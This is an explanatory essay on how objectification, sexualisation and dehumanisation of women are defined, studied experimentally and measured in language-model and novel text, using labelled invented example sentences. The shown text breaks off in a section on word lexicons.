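# Objectification and sexualisation of women and girls in language model descriptions

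## What do objectification, sexualisation and dehumanisation mean?

Objectification means treating or describing a person as a thing, such as a tool, one interchangeable item among many, or something without a point of view. Feminist writers developed the idea while criticising pornography and advertising, and psychologists later used it to study body shame and eating disorders. More recently, researchers have turned to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask whether these models, when writing stories, character portraits, picture captions and instructions for image generators, describe women and girls by their faces and bodies but men by their plans, power and intellect.

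The pattern needs no sexual content. Here are two invented sketches, of the kind a model might return to a user who wants a character in charge of a harbour office:

> Ruth Keller, 34, runs the harbour office. She is slim and graceful, with chestnut hair that falls past her shoulders, and her warm smile puts every visitor at ease.

> Paul Keller, 34, runs the harbour office. He is rewriting the night schedule after two near-collisions, distrusts the new radar, and plans to run the whole port before he turns forty.

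The first sketch describes how Ruth looks but not what she thinks, while the second gives Paul a problem to solve, an opinion and an ambition without describing his face. Nothing in the first sketch is rude, and some readers would call it the kinder of the two. One such pair would prove nothing, since a novelist may have reasons to begin with a character's hair. It becomes a pattern when hundreds of descriptions of women and men differ in the same way.

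A language model can produce Ruth's sketch without holding any view of women. It generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training. Developers first run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If books and web pages follow "She is" with "slim" more often than with "redrawing", the model will tend to do the same. In alignment training, developers then show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models compare its answers, and adjust the numbers again to make the preferred kind more likely. The model then follows instructions better and produces less of what raters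 mark down, such as slurs and unwanted explicit material. A detail like Ruth's chestnut hair is less likely to be marked down, since a rater who sees only her sketch has little reason to object to it.

### The features of objectification

In *Objectification* (1995), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum distinguished seven ways of treating a person as a thing. The philosopher Rae Langton added three more in 2009, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* gives both lists. The lines in the right-hand column are invented.

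| Feature | What it consists in | A line of description that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | using the person as a tool for someone else's purposes | "Ruth was what got Paul through the week." |
| Denial of autonomy | treating her as unable to decide for herself | "Paul had settled where she would live and what she would study." |
| Inertness | treating her as unable to act | "Ruth sat by the window like a vase while the others argued." |
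| Fungibility | treating her as exchangeable for others of her kind, or for a thing | "One of the blondes from the front desk brought coffee." |
| Violability | treating her as something that others may break or break into | "He turned her chin to the light with his thumb, to see her better." |
| Ownership | treating her as property | "He had the boat, the house on the point, and Ruth." |
| Denial of subjectivity | leaving her experience and feelings out of account | "Ruth cried at the airport, which cost them ten minutes." |
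| Reduction to body (Langton) | identifying her with her body or its parts | "A pair of long legs came in and asked for the manager." |
| Reduction to appearance (Langton) | treating her mainly in terms of how she looks | "The new surgeon was stunning, with green eyes." |
| Silencing (Langton) | treating her as if she could not speak | "They discussed Ruth's contract for an hour, and Ruth smiled." |

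Nussbaum's seven features do not always occur together, even in how people treat things. A ballpoint pen has nearly all of them. A Monet painting is inert, has an owner and has no feelings, but people don't regard it as interchangeable with other paintings or as acceptable to smash. Parents deny small children autonomy without treating them as interchangeable. In Marx's account of factory work, the employer treats workers as tools and as replaceable, but hardly as inert, since he pays for their activity. Nussbaum therefore declined to say how many features objectification requires. She called it a loose "cluster-term" that people sometimes apply because of one feature, but more often when several occur together.

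She gave two of the features special weight. Respecting a woman's autonomy rules out most of the others, because someone who treats her as autonomous can hardly also treat her as a mere tool, as inert, as property or as someone whose feelings do not count. She thought instrumentality was the most morally dangerous feature. A slave owner who regards a person as a tool easily stops asking what that person feels or why he should not hurt them, although neither step follows logically.

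Ruth's sketch is a mild case by these standards. Nobody owns or violates her, and the sketch doesn't mention her feelings. It most clearly matches Langton's reduction to appearance, with a trace of inertness, since Ruth only holds her job and smiles. Someone using only Nussbaum's seven features might not classify the sketch as objectifying.

### Harmless objectification, and the quarrel over the list

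The feminist writers Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin saw objectification as close to the centre of what is wrong with relations between men and women. Nussbaum agreed that it is often a serious wrong but denied that it always is. For example, a woman who rests her head on her lover's stomach is using him as a pillow. Nussbaum saw no harm in this so long as he would not mind, it does not hurt him, and the woman generally treats him as more than a pillow.

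In her longer example, a woman is about to leave town for an important interview when a man tells her not to bother: "You can just send them some pictures." From an acquaintance, the remark is almost certainly offensive, because it ignores her accomplishments and treats a photograph as a substitute for her. It is worse from a lover who regularly belittles her work. But if the speaker is a lover or close friend whose respect she is sure of, she may take it as a welcome compliment that adds something to her without taking anything away. The same distinction between adding and taking away is useful for thinking about generated descriptions. Mentioning Ruth's hair would do no harm in a sketch that also included the near-collisions and her doubts about the radar.

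In fiction, a character may objectify someone while the work as a whole does not. In Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl*, a father and daughter regard their spouses as fine pieces in a collection, and James leads the reader to judge them for it. Nussbaum compared this with a 1995 *Playboy* item that showed photographs of an actress playing in a tennis tournament, her skirt hiked up, over the caption "Why We Love Tennis". Nothing around the caption invites the reader to criticise it. A model-written story in which a boor leers at his colleague may or may not lead the reader to judge him, and counting the words it uses will not show whether it does.

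The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several criticisms of Nussbaum's account. MacKinnon and Dworkin held that women's consent to sexual use is not true consent while men and women are unequal, so a good understanding between two people cannot make that use acceptable. Lina Papadaki thinks the definition is far too broad. If using a taxi driver as a means of getting home counts as objectification, nearly everyone objectifies nearly everyone every day. She also fears that if the word is so loosely tied to wrongdoing, the fight against harmful objectification will weaken. Nancy Bauer doubts that a list of criteria can work. In her view, people who share the feminist outlook recognise sexual objectification when they see it, and no set of criteria will identify it for people who do not share that outlook.

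Papadaki's complaint is fairly easy to answer by reserving the word "objectification" for cases where someone treats a person as *merely* a tool or reduces her to a body. Bauer's is more of a problem for researchers who study language models, because they cannot read all of ten thousand stories and have to tell a computer what to look for.

### Objectification theory

One reason it matters how a language model describes a fictional woman is the effect on people who read the description. Fredrickson and Roberts (1997) proposed in *Objectification Theory* that in a culture where others routinely look at and judge women's bodies, girls and women learn to take the onlooker's view as their main view of their own bodies. Psychologists call this self-objectification. The theory holds that they then habitually monitor their appearance, which creates more occasions for shame and anxiety, leaves less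 room for complete absorption in a task, and dulls awareness of internal bodily sensations. Fredrickson and Roberts argued that, over the years, such experiences may help account for depression, sexual dysfunction and eating disorders, which affect women disproportionately.

Most of these links hold up as correlations, but their strength varies between countries. *Self-Objectification, Body Surveillance, and Body Shame Across Countries* (2026) compares women in five countries. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, self-objectification correlated with body monitoring at 0.63 in the United States, 0.52 in Britain, 0.31 in Thailand and 0.15 in Israel. Its correlation with body shame was 0.44 in the United States and 0.08 in Israel, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. The Israeli and Thai women answered a different version of the questionnaire from the American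 and British women. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because Belgian women answered both versions in separate studies, and the version used in Israel gave the higher correlation with monitoring.

There is less evidence from studies that follow people over time. *Self-Objectification and Adolescent Depressive Symptoms* (2026) surveyed adolescents in three waves. Those who self-objectified more at the start reported more body shame at the second wave and more depressive symptoms at the third, though the effects were small (standardised coefficients of about 0.15 and 0.10). In *Reducing self-objectification*, Becker, Hill and colleagues (2013) noted an earlier finding that body shame appeared to connect self-objectification with eating disorder symptoms when researchers measured all three at once, but not when they followed women over time.

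Experiments, the best test of cause, have given the theory mixed support. In 1998 Fredrickson and colleagues had women take a difficult mathematics test in either a swimsuit or a sweater. The swimsuit group did worse, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In *Brains over beauty*, Zola and Engeln (2023) reviewed eleven similar experiments and judged that eight were probably too small to detect the effects they were testing for. They then ran a larger, preregistered experiment in which 407 college women did mental arithmetic that taxes working memory. They filmed two groups from the neck down, telling one of them that men would later evaluate the videos for a dating study, and did not film a third. Self-objectification rose moderately in both filmed groups, but the filmed women were no slower or less accurate than the others, and their mood and satisfaction with their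 bodies were no worse.

So a camera can lead a woman to see herself as an onlooker would, but the expected harm did not appear within one session, and the effect of years of this remains an open question. A recent review, *The psychological mechanism of Self-objectification* (2025), reports extensive empirical support for the theory but finds that causal evidence is still missing for several stages, including internalising the onlooker's view and self-monitoring. Men self-objectify too, although the meta-analysis *Self-objectification is (Still) gendered* (2025) finds that the difference between the sexes remains marked. The effect of media on self-objectification is the link most directly relevant to generated text. *The Body as a Battlefield* (2025) reports that media that sexualise people or idealise appearance increase self-objectification, but a further study would be needed to show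 the same for a chatbot's prose.

### Sexualisation

The usual definition of sexualisation comes from a task force of psychologists, in the American Psychological Association's *Report of the APA Task Force on the Sexualization of Girls* (2007). Sexualisation occurs when any one of these conditions holds:

- others value a person only for sexual appeal or behaviour, to the exclusion of everything else about her;
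- others hold her to a standard that equates physical attractiveness, in a narrow sense, with being sexy;
- others sexually objectify her, making her a thing for their sexual use instead of seeing someone who can act and decide for herself;
- someone inappropriately imposes sexuality on her.

The task force gives an example of sexualised description, in which a local journalist emphasises the sex appeal of a girls' football team to attract fans, even though what matters is how they play. It placed such cases on a continuum from looking at someone in a sexual way to trafficking and abuse. It thought imposed sexuality was especially relevant to children, but much of the research it reviewed is about women of college age and older because there were few studies of girls.

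The definition needs adapting for generated text because an invented character has no wishes to override. The nearest equivalent of imposed sexuality is a sexual emphasis that the task did not call for, as when a user asks for a story about a harbour manager and the model gives her a sultry voice and a tight skirt. This can happen without full objectification, since she may also be the only character who understands the radar.

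Mentioning someone's looks is different from sexualising them. A missing-person notice is mostly physical description, and Ruth's sketch pays close attention to her hair but has nothing sexual in it. A model's texts show appearance bias if they link appearance words with women more than with men, and this can happen without any sexualisation.

Erotica about willing adults, written at an adult's request, is not sexualisation in this sense either, because the request called for the sexual emphasis. The American Psychological Association likewise separates sexualisation from healthy sexuality, which involves mutual respect between consenting partners. Erotica can still objectify. Nussbaum contrasted the lovers in D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, who attend to each other's bodies in a mutual and roughly equal way, with a hard-core novel whose heroine exists to undergo violence.

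Fake sexual images of real women are the clearest case of imposed sexuality. The victim is a real woman who did not consent, and someone chose her and asked a program for the picture. The remedy is largely to stop users from making such requests and programs from fulfilling them. A model that adds a tight skirt to its description of a harbour manager poses a different problem, because nobody asked for that detail.

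### Dehumanisation

Kant, whom MacKinnon and Dworkin partly follow, feared that sexual desire outside marriage turns a person into a thing and so takes away her humanity. Whether objectification is a form of dehumanisation depends on what one takes humanity to be. In *Dehumanization* (2006), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that people use the word "humanity" in two senses. One covers what separates humans from other animals, such as refinement, self-control, moral sensibility and higher thought. The other covers what people regard as basic to human nature, whether or not animals share it, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and the capacity to act on one's own will. In three studies, Haslam and his colleagues had people rate personality traits on both senses. The two sets of ratings were unrelated or negatively related, which suggests that these are separate ideas.

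Denying someone the uniquely human qualities likens her to an animal, which Haslam called animalistic dehumanisation. It tends to go with disgust and contempt, and typically occurs in hatred between ethnic groups. Mechanistic dehumanisation denies her the typical human qualities and likens her to an object or a machine. It usually goes with indifference, requires no hostility and can occur in ordinary dealings between individuals. One of Haslam's main examples is a style of medicine that treats the patient as a passive body to work on.

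Haslam linked objectification to the mechanistic form of dehumanisation. This closely matches Nussbaum's list, since he expected people dehumanised in this way to seem inert, passive and interchangeable. He also expected descriptions of them to focus on superficial attributes, which fits Ruth's sketch. However, the two forms can occur together. Haslam's example is violent pornography, which both objectifies and degrades women. He also cites an older feminist argument that all cultures place women closer than men to nature and animals.

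Ruth does not fit the mechanistic form perfectly, because her smile is warm and machines are cold. Warmth is one of the qualities that Haslam counts as typically human, but her sketch gives her no will, curiosity or depth. A reader might therefore credit her with feelings and still doubt that she has plans. Psychologists have run experiments to test whether people who look at objectified women judge them this way.

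## Does objectifying a woman deny her full humanity?

The claim that objectification is a form of dehumanisation holds that someone who attends only to a woman's looks comes to see her as less of a person, even if he admires her, means to compliment her and would never compare her to an animal. It would be an unusual form, since dehumanisation usually brings to mind a propagandist calling his enemies rats. In the strongest version of the claim, observers perceive the woman much as they perceive a thing without a mind. *Seeing Eye to Body*, a review by supporters of the idea, calls this "literal objectification".

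Other psychologists distinguish objectification from dehumanisation. *Gratitude Heals* (2025) treats instrumentality, the first feature on Nussbaum's list, as the feature that defines objectification and sets it apart. A man could use a woman as a tool while knowing that she has a mind, so experiments are needed to find out whether he also thinks less of her mind.

### Writing about a woman's looks

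In *Objectifying Sarah Palin*, Heflick and Goldenberg (2009) reported what they believed was the first experiment on how attention to a woman's appearance changes other people's view of her. About four weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, they asked 133 students, 37 of them men, to write about either Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice president, or the actress Angelina Jolie. They randomly assigned some students to write about the woman's appearance and the rest to write about her as a person.

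The students then rated how well 25 traits, such as "helpful" and "impulsive", described the woman, and how essential each trait was to human nature. Heflick and Goldenberg correlated the two sets of ratings for each student. A high correlation means the student thought the woman had the traits he or she considered most human. The correlation averaged 0.43 among students who had written about the person and 0.25 among those who had written about her appearance. The appearance group also rated her as less competent, at 4.4 compared with 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Both effects were about the same for Palin and Jolie.

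The students who wrote about looks were, if anything, slightly more complimentary, and the analysis adjusted for how positive each text was, so dislike doesn't explain the result. This finding is the main experimental support for the idea that praise can dehumanise.

In a later experiment by Heflick and colleagues, attention to appearance lowered the warmth, competence and morality that people ascribed to a woman but not to a man, according to *Measuring objectification through the Body Inversion Paradigm* (Zogmaister, Durante and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed the ways psychologists measure objectification. This difference suggests that the Palin result wasn't entirely due to what students had fresh in mind. Students who had just written about Palin as a person, rather than about her hair, would have been thinking more about her character when they reached the trait questions, but the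 same should happen when people write about a man.

The 2009 experiment attracted a lot of press because it involved Palin. Students whose texts dwelt more on her looks were less likely to say they would vote for her ticket, although the difference between the two assigned groups fell just short of statistical significance. In Pacific Standard's *Peeling Away the Media Reaction to ‘Objectifying Sarah Palin’*, Heflick and Goldenberg complained that people took the study to show that beauty and competence are incompatible. The study did not test this, because it varied what the students paid attention to, not how attractive the woman was.

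### Swimsuits and animal words

*Objectification leads to depersonalization* (Loughnan, Haslam and colleagues, 2010) used photographs to compare how people judge someone who appears as a sexualised body with how they judge someone who does not. In-Mind's *Look in my eyes. I said in my eyes!*, a magazine article on this research, says the sexualised pictures showed a body in a swimsuit or underwear, while the others highlighted the face. In the first study, participants attributed less mind to the objectified women and granted them lower moral status, meaning less claim to other people's concern. The second study found the same for objectified men and women, and participants also attributed less competence and less capacity to feel pain to them.

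Vaes, Paladino and Puvia (2011), in *Are sexualized women complete human beings?*, measured quick associations instead of stated opinions. In tasks of this kind, people sort pictures and words with two keys. The pictures share a key with human-related words in one part of the task and with animal-related words in the other. People who sort faster in the second part probably associate the pictures more strongly with the animal words than with the human words. Vaes and his colleagues used publicity photographs of men and women, some objectified and some not. Only the objectified women had weaker links with human words, and this held for both male and female participants.

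Men and women seemed to dehumanise sexualised women for different reasons. In a further study, prompting participants to think about sex made men, but not women, dehumanise the women in the pictures. The more women distanced themselves from sexualised women, the more they dehumanised them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyone Judges Sexy Women* speculates that they may see such women as giving all women a bad name, or as setting a standard of beauty that other women can't reach.

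A fast key press is weak evidence of what someone believes. He may link a bikini with animal words because both remind him of sex, and still have no doubt that the woman wearing it is human.

These findings also differ in the kind of dehumanisation they show. The students who wrote about Palin's appearance saw less of what people regard as basic human nature in her, which is Haslam's mechanistic form of dehumanisation, while the sexualised photographs were associated with animals. Kasey Lynn Morris and Jamie Goldenberg suggested that focusing on a woman's beauty and focusing on her sexuality have different effects. *Women as Animals, Women as Objects* (Morris, Goldenberg and Boyd, 2018) then reported experiments that supported this: people saw a woman as more like an object when they focused on her beauty, and more like an animal when they focused on her sexuality. If this is right, a description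 that praises a woman's face and one that lingers on her hips may both dehumanise her, but in different ways.

### Upside-down bodies

In 2012 Philippe Bernard and colleagues claimed that even the visual system processes sexualised women the way it processes objects. People recognise faces and bodies partly from the arrangement of their parts, so turning a picture upside down makes a person much harder to recognise, but has less effect on most objects. They reasoned that if people see sexualised women as objects, turning pictures of the women upside down should make little difference to how well people recognise them.

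In the test that Zogmaister and colleagues describe, 78 participants saw 48 photographs of sexualised men and women, half of them upside down. Each photograph appeared for a quarter of a second, followed by a one-second blank. Participants then saw it next to its mirror image and chose the one they had seen before. They did worse with upside-down men than with upright men, but recognised women equally well either way.

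The original experiment used different photographs for the upright and upside-down conditions. Schmidt and Kistemaker repeated it with each picture shown both ways. With the pictures oriented as in the original, they got the same result, but with the orientations swapped, the effect appeared for women and vanished for men. They attributed this to symmetry. The task is to tell a picture from its mirror image, which is easier when the pose is asymmetrical, and the upside-down women happened to have more asymmetrical poses than the upright ones. Schmidt (2015), in *Response*, added that the original experiment had only about a 28 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one it observed for women, so its failure to detect one was weak evidence that there was none.

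Bernard, Gervais and colleagues (2015), in *Commentary: “The sexualized-body-inversion hypothesis revisited”*, replied that the differences in symmetry were not statistically significant, and that in Schmidt and Kistemaker's data people recognised lopsided women in upside-down photographs no better than symmetrical ones. They had also reproduced their result by showing every photograph both upright and upside down, although Schmidt pointed out that this experiment had 21 participants.

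Zogmaister and colleagues tried to resolve the question. They too found a stronger effect for men when they showed the original photographs to 101 people. The difference between men and women disappeared when another 100 people saw new photographs of scantily dressed models, and a third group of 100 who saw the same models fully dressed showed no difference either. Zogmaister and colleagues also cite *Understanding the mechanisms behind the sexualized-body inversion hypothesis* (Cogoni, Carnaghi and colleagues, 2018), which found that turning naked female mannequins upside down impaired recognition as much as it did for dressed women. By the test's logic, this would mean that people see mannequins as fully human.

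One finding avoids some of these criticisms because it compares responses to the same pictures. In *From Sex Objects to Human Beings* (2015), Bernard's group gave some participants humanising information about the sexualised women they were about to see. Those participants found the women harder to recognise upside down, as people normally do with bodies, while participants without the information did not. A few words about a person may change how others look at her. But the general claim that people see sexualised women as they see objects depends too much on one set of photographs to count as evidence here.

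### A different kind of mind

In *More Than a Body*, Gray, Knobe and colleagues (2011) argued that focusing on someone's body changes the kind of mind people see in them, whereas all the accounts so far assume that it makes people see less of a mind. Earlier research had found that people judge minds on two scales, agency (the capacity to plan, act and control oneself) and experience (the capacity to feel pain, pleasure and emotion). People see a robot, for example, as having some agency but little experience. In six experiments, Gray and colleagues tested their prediction that a focus on the body lowers perceived agency and raises perceived experience.

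In the first study, 159 people in university dining halls read a few lines about a student named Erin or Aaron. Some saw a photograph of only the student's face, and others saw one that also showed the upper body. They rated the student's capacities for agency and experience from 1 to 5, where 3 meant as capable as the average person. Showing the body lowered ratings of agency from 3.23 to 2.90 and raised ratings of experience from 3.38 to 3.65, for both Erin and Aaron.

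The second experiment kept the pictures constant. Twenty-eight people looked at pairs of women's faces, rating one woman in each pair on how smart and capable she looked and the other on how pretty and sexy. They then judged which of the two was more capable of things like planning and self-control (agency) and pleasure and fear (experience). The same woman seemed to have less agency and more experience when people had just rated her attractiveness rather than her competence.

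In the third experiment, Gray and colleagues showed each of 565 people recruited online a clothed or naked portrait of one of ten adult film actors, five men and five women. The photographer had matched each pair of portraits for pose, expression and lighting. Nakedness lowered perceived agency from 3.26 to 2.92 and raised perceived experience from 3.18 to 3.28. In the fourth, 67 people saw one woman clothed, naked, or in a sexual pose from the cover of a film. Perceived agency fell from 2.92 to 2.76 to 2.58 across the three pictures, and perceived experience rose from 2.91 to 3.18 to 3.45, though only the difference between the clothed and sexual pictures was statistically reliable.

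In the fifth experiment, 83 people read descriptions of two men instead of looking at pictures. Michael had double-jointed wrists, type A blood and a pulse of 80. Jeffrey remembered names by linking them to other words, and found his way around a new city with a mental map. Readers tended to blame Jeffrey more when both men left a restaurant without paying, and to think Michael suffered more when a mugger attacked them both.

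In the last experiment, participants chose tasks for a male partner in another room. They had 40 chances to give him an uncomfortable electric shock, and the researchers asked them to give as many as they judged safe. (He was working with the researchers and received none.) Those who had seen a photograph of him shirtless chose 8.0 shocks on average, while those who had seen him in a shirt chose 13.7. The analysis included only 35 people, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that seeing someone as a body makes it easier to hurt them.

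Gray and colleagues explain this by a habit of thought they call Platonic dualism. In their account, people separate reason from the body and its passions, so focusing on someone's body makes that person seem more capable of feeling and less capable of reasoning, more like an animal than a stone. They think this view can harm a woman by costing her a job, and that the protectiveness that comes with it may override her wishes. They connect this view with benevolent sexism, the attitude that women are precious and need men to look after them.

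The evidence has held up fairly well. FORRT's *More than a body*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt, by Feldman and Ivard in 2021, whose summary reports that every finding replicated. But the original measures were rough. In the first experiment, answers to the three questions about experience were barely consistent with one another, and Gray and colleagues dropped the question about hunger. "Redistribution" also fits the third experiment only loosely, because ratings of agency fell by three times as much as ratings of experience rose, so the naked actors were seen as having less mind overall.

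Participants were also far from seeing the people they rated as objects. Those who saw Erin or Aaron's body rated the student's agency at 2.90, where 3 is an average person. Even the woman in the sexual pose scored 2.58, which means participants thought she had somewhat less self-control than most people.

### Do objectified people seem to feel more or less?

Loughnan and colleagues found that objectified people seemed less able to feel pain, and Gray and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Distinguishing beauty from sex doesn't resolve the conflict, because Loughnan's pictures showed sexualised bodies. If such bodies remind viewers of animals, the people pictured should seem especially able to feel.

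Gray and colleagues suggest that hostility makes the difference. When men in a study by Cikara and colleagues looked at sexualised women, those who scored higher on hostile sexism, the view that women are out to control men, showed less activity in brain regions that people use to think about minds. Benevolent sexism had no such link. Hostility might also explain why, as In-Mind reports, people blamed sexually objectified victims of acquaintance rape more than other victims and thought they had suffered less. Redistribution would lead one to expect less blame and more perceived suffering. When people already suspect that a woman brought something on herself, a focus on her body may well bring her no benefit.

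Most of these experiments test what people infer from pictures, so their results can be applied to written descriptions only with care, although Michael and Jeffrey show that a few lines of text can be enough to affect those inferences. Under all the accounts, a woman described by her body should seem less able to plan and decide, but the accounts differ on whether she should also seem less able to feel. The lines in the last column are invented.

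| If a focus on the body makes her seem... | Agency | Experience | A description that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| like an object | lower | lower | "The new harbour manager is slim and chestnut-haired, and looks well against the grey of the quay." |
| like an animal | lower | about the same | "Ruth prowled the quay all morning and purred when Paul brought her lunch." |
| like someone with a different kind of mind | lower | higher | "Ruth's hands shake when a storm warning comes in, and she cries for every boat that is late." |

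So a finding that descriptions give women less agency can't by itself show which account is right. Górska, Budziszewska and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiencer, An Animal or An Object?*, compared the three accounts for men and found that drawing attention to a man's erection lowered his perceived agency, which all three predict. Telling the accounts apart in text requires counting mentions of feelings as well as plans. If Gray and colleagues are right, a count of emotion words alone could even make a story's treatment of its heroine look favourable when the story has only given her more feeling and less agency.

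### Over's objection: less human, or just less liked?

The psychologist Harriet Over doubts much of the evidence for dehumanisation in general. In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021), she pointed out that people compare those they admire to animals, for example by calling them lions, as well as their enemies. Propagandists who call a group vermin often also call it greedy, treacherous or criminal, though vermin cannot be treacherous. Many experiments also ask about human qualities that are desirable, so a participant who denies that an outsider is refined or considerate may simply dislike him.

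This objection applies to some of the work on objectification. Gray and colleagues measured agency in several experiments by asking about self-control, planning and "acting morally". A participant who disapproves of pornography might rate an actress low on self-control and morality without having any view on whether she can think. The objection is weaker against the third experiment, because it also asked about memory, thought and communication, and weaker still against the second, because it used ordinary photographs of the women's faces. Heflick and Goldenberg also have a good reply, because they adjusted for how positively the students wrote and included unflattering traits such as "impulsive" in their list.

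Over's objection now holds only as a point about degree. None of these participants thought that Palin was a machine. As Zogmaister and colleagues note, researchers mostly use "objectification" as a metaphor for giving people *less* humanity and seeing them as *more like* objects. That use is defensible, but it is easy to forget that the claim is about degree when someone reports that a text "dehumanises" women.

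### Manne's objection: misogyny needs a human target

In *Down Girl* (2018), the philosopher Kate Manne argues against the common idea that people treat others brutally because they fail to see them as human. A woman who is seen as human can be a friend, but she can also be a rival, traitor or upstart, and people punish rivals and traitors in ways that would make no sense with an object. One of Manne's main examples is Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in California in 2014 and left a long account of his resentment of women. He took for granted that women had preferences, feelings and the power to choose, and he hated them for not choosing to love him.

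Manne proposes that a sexist society treats women as human *givers*, who owe men attention, affection and care, and who deserve punishment if they withhold these things or ask for them for themselves. This fits the sketch of Ruth fairly well. "Her warm smile puts every visitor at ease" describes a human being, since an object couldn't do this. But her warmth is all directed at other people, and the sketch doesn't mention anything she wants for herself.

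A defender of the older view can reply that recognising someone's humanity takes more than knowing that she has a mind. It also requires giving her purposes some weight, which Rodger plainly did not do. This seems right, but it changes the subject from what people believe about women to how much they care about them. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith replies instead that people can think of someone as human and as less than human at the same time. That would explain why tormentors so often humiliate people they call animals. It also makes the claim harder to test, since evidence that tormentors see their victims as human no longer counts against it.

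Manne's argument does not rule out that objectification can be dehumanising, but it shows that hostility to women is poor evidence of dehumanisation. A story that calls its heroine a scheming liar may be thoroughly misogynistic while giving her more agency than any other character.

### When "dehumanising" is the right word

A text dehumanises a woman if it presents her as unable to think and choose, as unable to feel, or as someone whose thoughts and feelings don't matter, and if it gives the reader no reason to reject that picture. *What drives female objectification?* (2019) uses a stricter standard for objectification, which requires that a person seem to lack both agency and the capacity to feel. That standard is too strict for dehumanisation, because in the form Haslam calls animalistic, people are still seen as having appetites and emotions.

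Leaving out a woman's thoughts and feelings begins to count as dehumanising when the task calls for them, as a character sketch does, and when the same writer includes them for comparable men. The omission isn't enough on its own, since a missing-person notice leaves them out too. Animal comparisons and insults also have to be judged in context. "She fought like a lioness" can praise a woman with a cause. "Paul never asked Ruth what she wanted, any more than he asked the dog" dehumanises Ruth if the story presents Paul's attitude as right; otherwise, it shows the reader what Paul is like.

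Ruth's original sketch does not meet this standard by itself. A thousand such sketches might, if the women never planned or decided anything and the men regularly did. Even then, naming the missing capacity first would be more accurate, because sketches that give women feelings but no plans differ from sketches that give them neither.

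## How can objectification be measured in generated text?

Researchers who look for objectification in large numbers of texts mostly measure how often women perform the actions described and how closely women are associated with words about looks. Neither measure would reveal that a story treats a woman as property, and researchers who measure carelessly can find a bias where there is none.

### Agency bias and appearance bias in novels

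In 1975, Mulvey described the male gaze, the idea that films, books and pictures show women as passive things for a heterosexual man to enjoy looking at. In *Reflecting the Male Gaze*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2024) split this idea into a part about passivity and a part about looks, proposed a measure for each, and tried both on old novels.

For passivity they used grammatical agency, which means being the doer of a verb. In "Bob was seen by Alice", Alice is the agent, even though Bob is the subject of the sentence. Their software finds the people in a text, sorts them into male and female, and labels each mention as an agent or not. Male agentivity is the share of mentions of male characters that are agents, and female agentivity is the same share for female characters. Then:

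> agency bias = (male agentivity ÷ female agentivity) − 1

In the paper's example, Alice sees Bob in the park, she waves to him, and Bob smiles and walks over. Alice is the agent in both of her mentions, and Bob is the agent in one of his three. The agency bias is Bob's share divided by Alice's, minus 1, or (1/3 ÷ 1) − 1 = −0.67. A positive score means that men act more often, and 0 means no difference. The scale is lopsided, because swapping Alice and Bob would give +2 instead of +0.67. When scores are averaged over many texts, those with very passive women can therefore outweigh an equal number with equally passive men.

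Appearance bias relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a program learns from text so that words used alike lie close together. The usual measure of closeness between two words is the cosine, which is 1 when their lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Luo and colleagues took about 1,000 appearance words from a learner's dictionary, such as "complexion", "dress" and "ugly". For each one they computed *s*, its closeness to female words ("she", "aunt", names of women) minus its closeness to male words. Then:

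> association score = mean of *s* ÷ standard deviation of *s*
>
> appearance bias = score after training on the novel − score before

The "before" embeddings came from Wikipedia and news articles, and Luo and colleagues trained them further on one novel at a time. A result of 0 means that this training did not change the link between women and looks. The researchers read it as a lack of bias, but the link may already have been unequal in the "before" embeddings. A high score can also come from how a book treats men. *Lady Audley's Secret*, by Mary Elizabeth Braddon, scored 1.575 because training on it moved the male words, but not the female words, away from the appearance words.

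The corpus was the 100 most downloaded books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, in August 2023. Removing those published before 1800 left 79 novels, most from between 1840 and 1940. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant average (p < 0.05).

| Novels | Number | Agency bias | Appearance bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79 | 0.067* | 0.176* |
| Male author | 54 | 0.090* | 0.164* |
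| Female author | 23 | 0.014 | 0.185 |
| Male first-person narrator | 22 | 0.144* | 0.186* |
| Female first-person narrator | 9 | 0.095 | 0.069 |

An agency bias of 0.067 means that a mention of a man was about 7 per cent more likely than a mention of a woman to make him the agent, which is a small difference. Luo and colleagues conclude that novels written from a male perspective systematically objectify women and that novels from a female perspective do not. Their results support the first claim for these books, but the second is weaker because the average appearance bias was higher for female authors than for male ones. The female authors' average was not statistically significant because there were fewer of these novels and their scores varied more, with a few very high and most below zero. Luo and colleagues tested each group against zero, but showing that the groups differ would require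 testing them against each other.

The two biases were only weakly correlated (0.104), so measuring one gives little information about the other. In novels that mentioned women more often, women also had more grammatical agency and were less associated with their looks, while the number of mentions of men made no difference. Luo and colleagues suggest that only the most important female characters get the agency and reduced focus on looks that even minor male characters have.

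Grammatical agency is a rough proxy for psychological agency. The invented line "Ruth prowled the quay all morning and purred at Paul" mentions Ruth and Paul once each, and only Ruth is an agent. Its agency bias is therefore −1, the most favourable score a woman can get, even though the line likens her to a cat. The measure also gives "Ruth blushed" the same weight as "Ruth resigned". A better measure would also record what kind of action each character takes. Earlier studies of films, Wikipedia and fairy tales that did this found that women acted more in matters of family, appearance and sex, and men more in work and violence.

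### Scoring words against a lexicon

The simplest way to measure how much a text focuses on looks is to count words from a lexicon, a fixed list of words related to one idea. The count is easy to check, but it misses any word that is not on the list. For example, if the list includes "slender" but not "willowy", a model's use of "willowy" is not counted.

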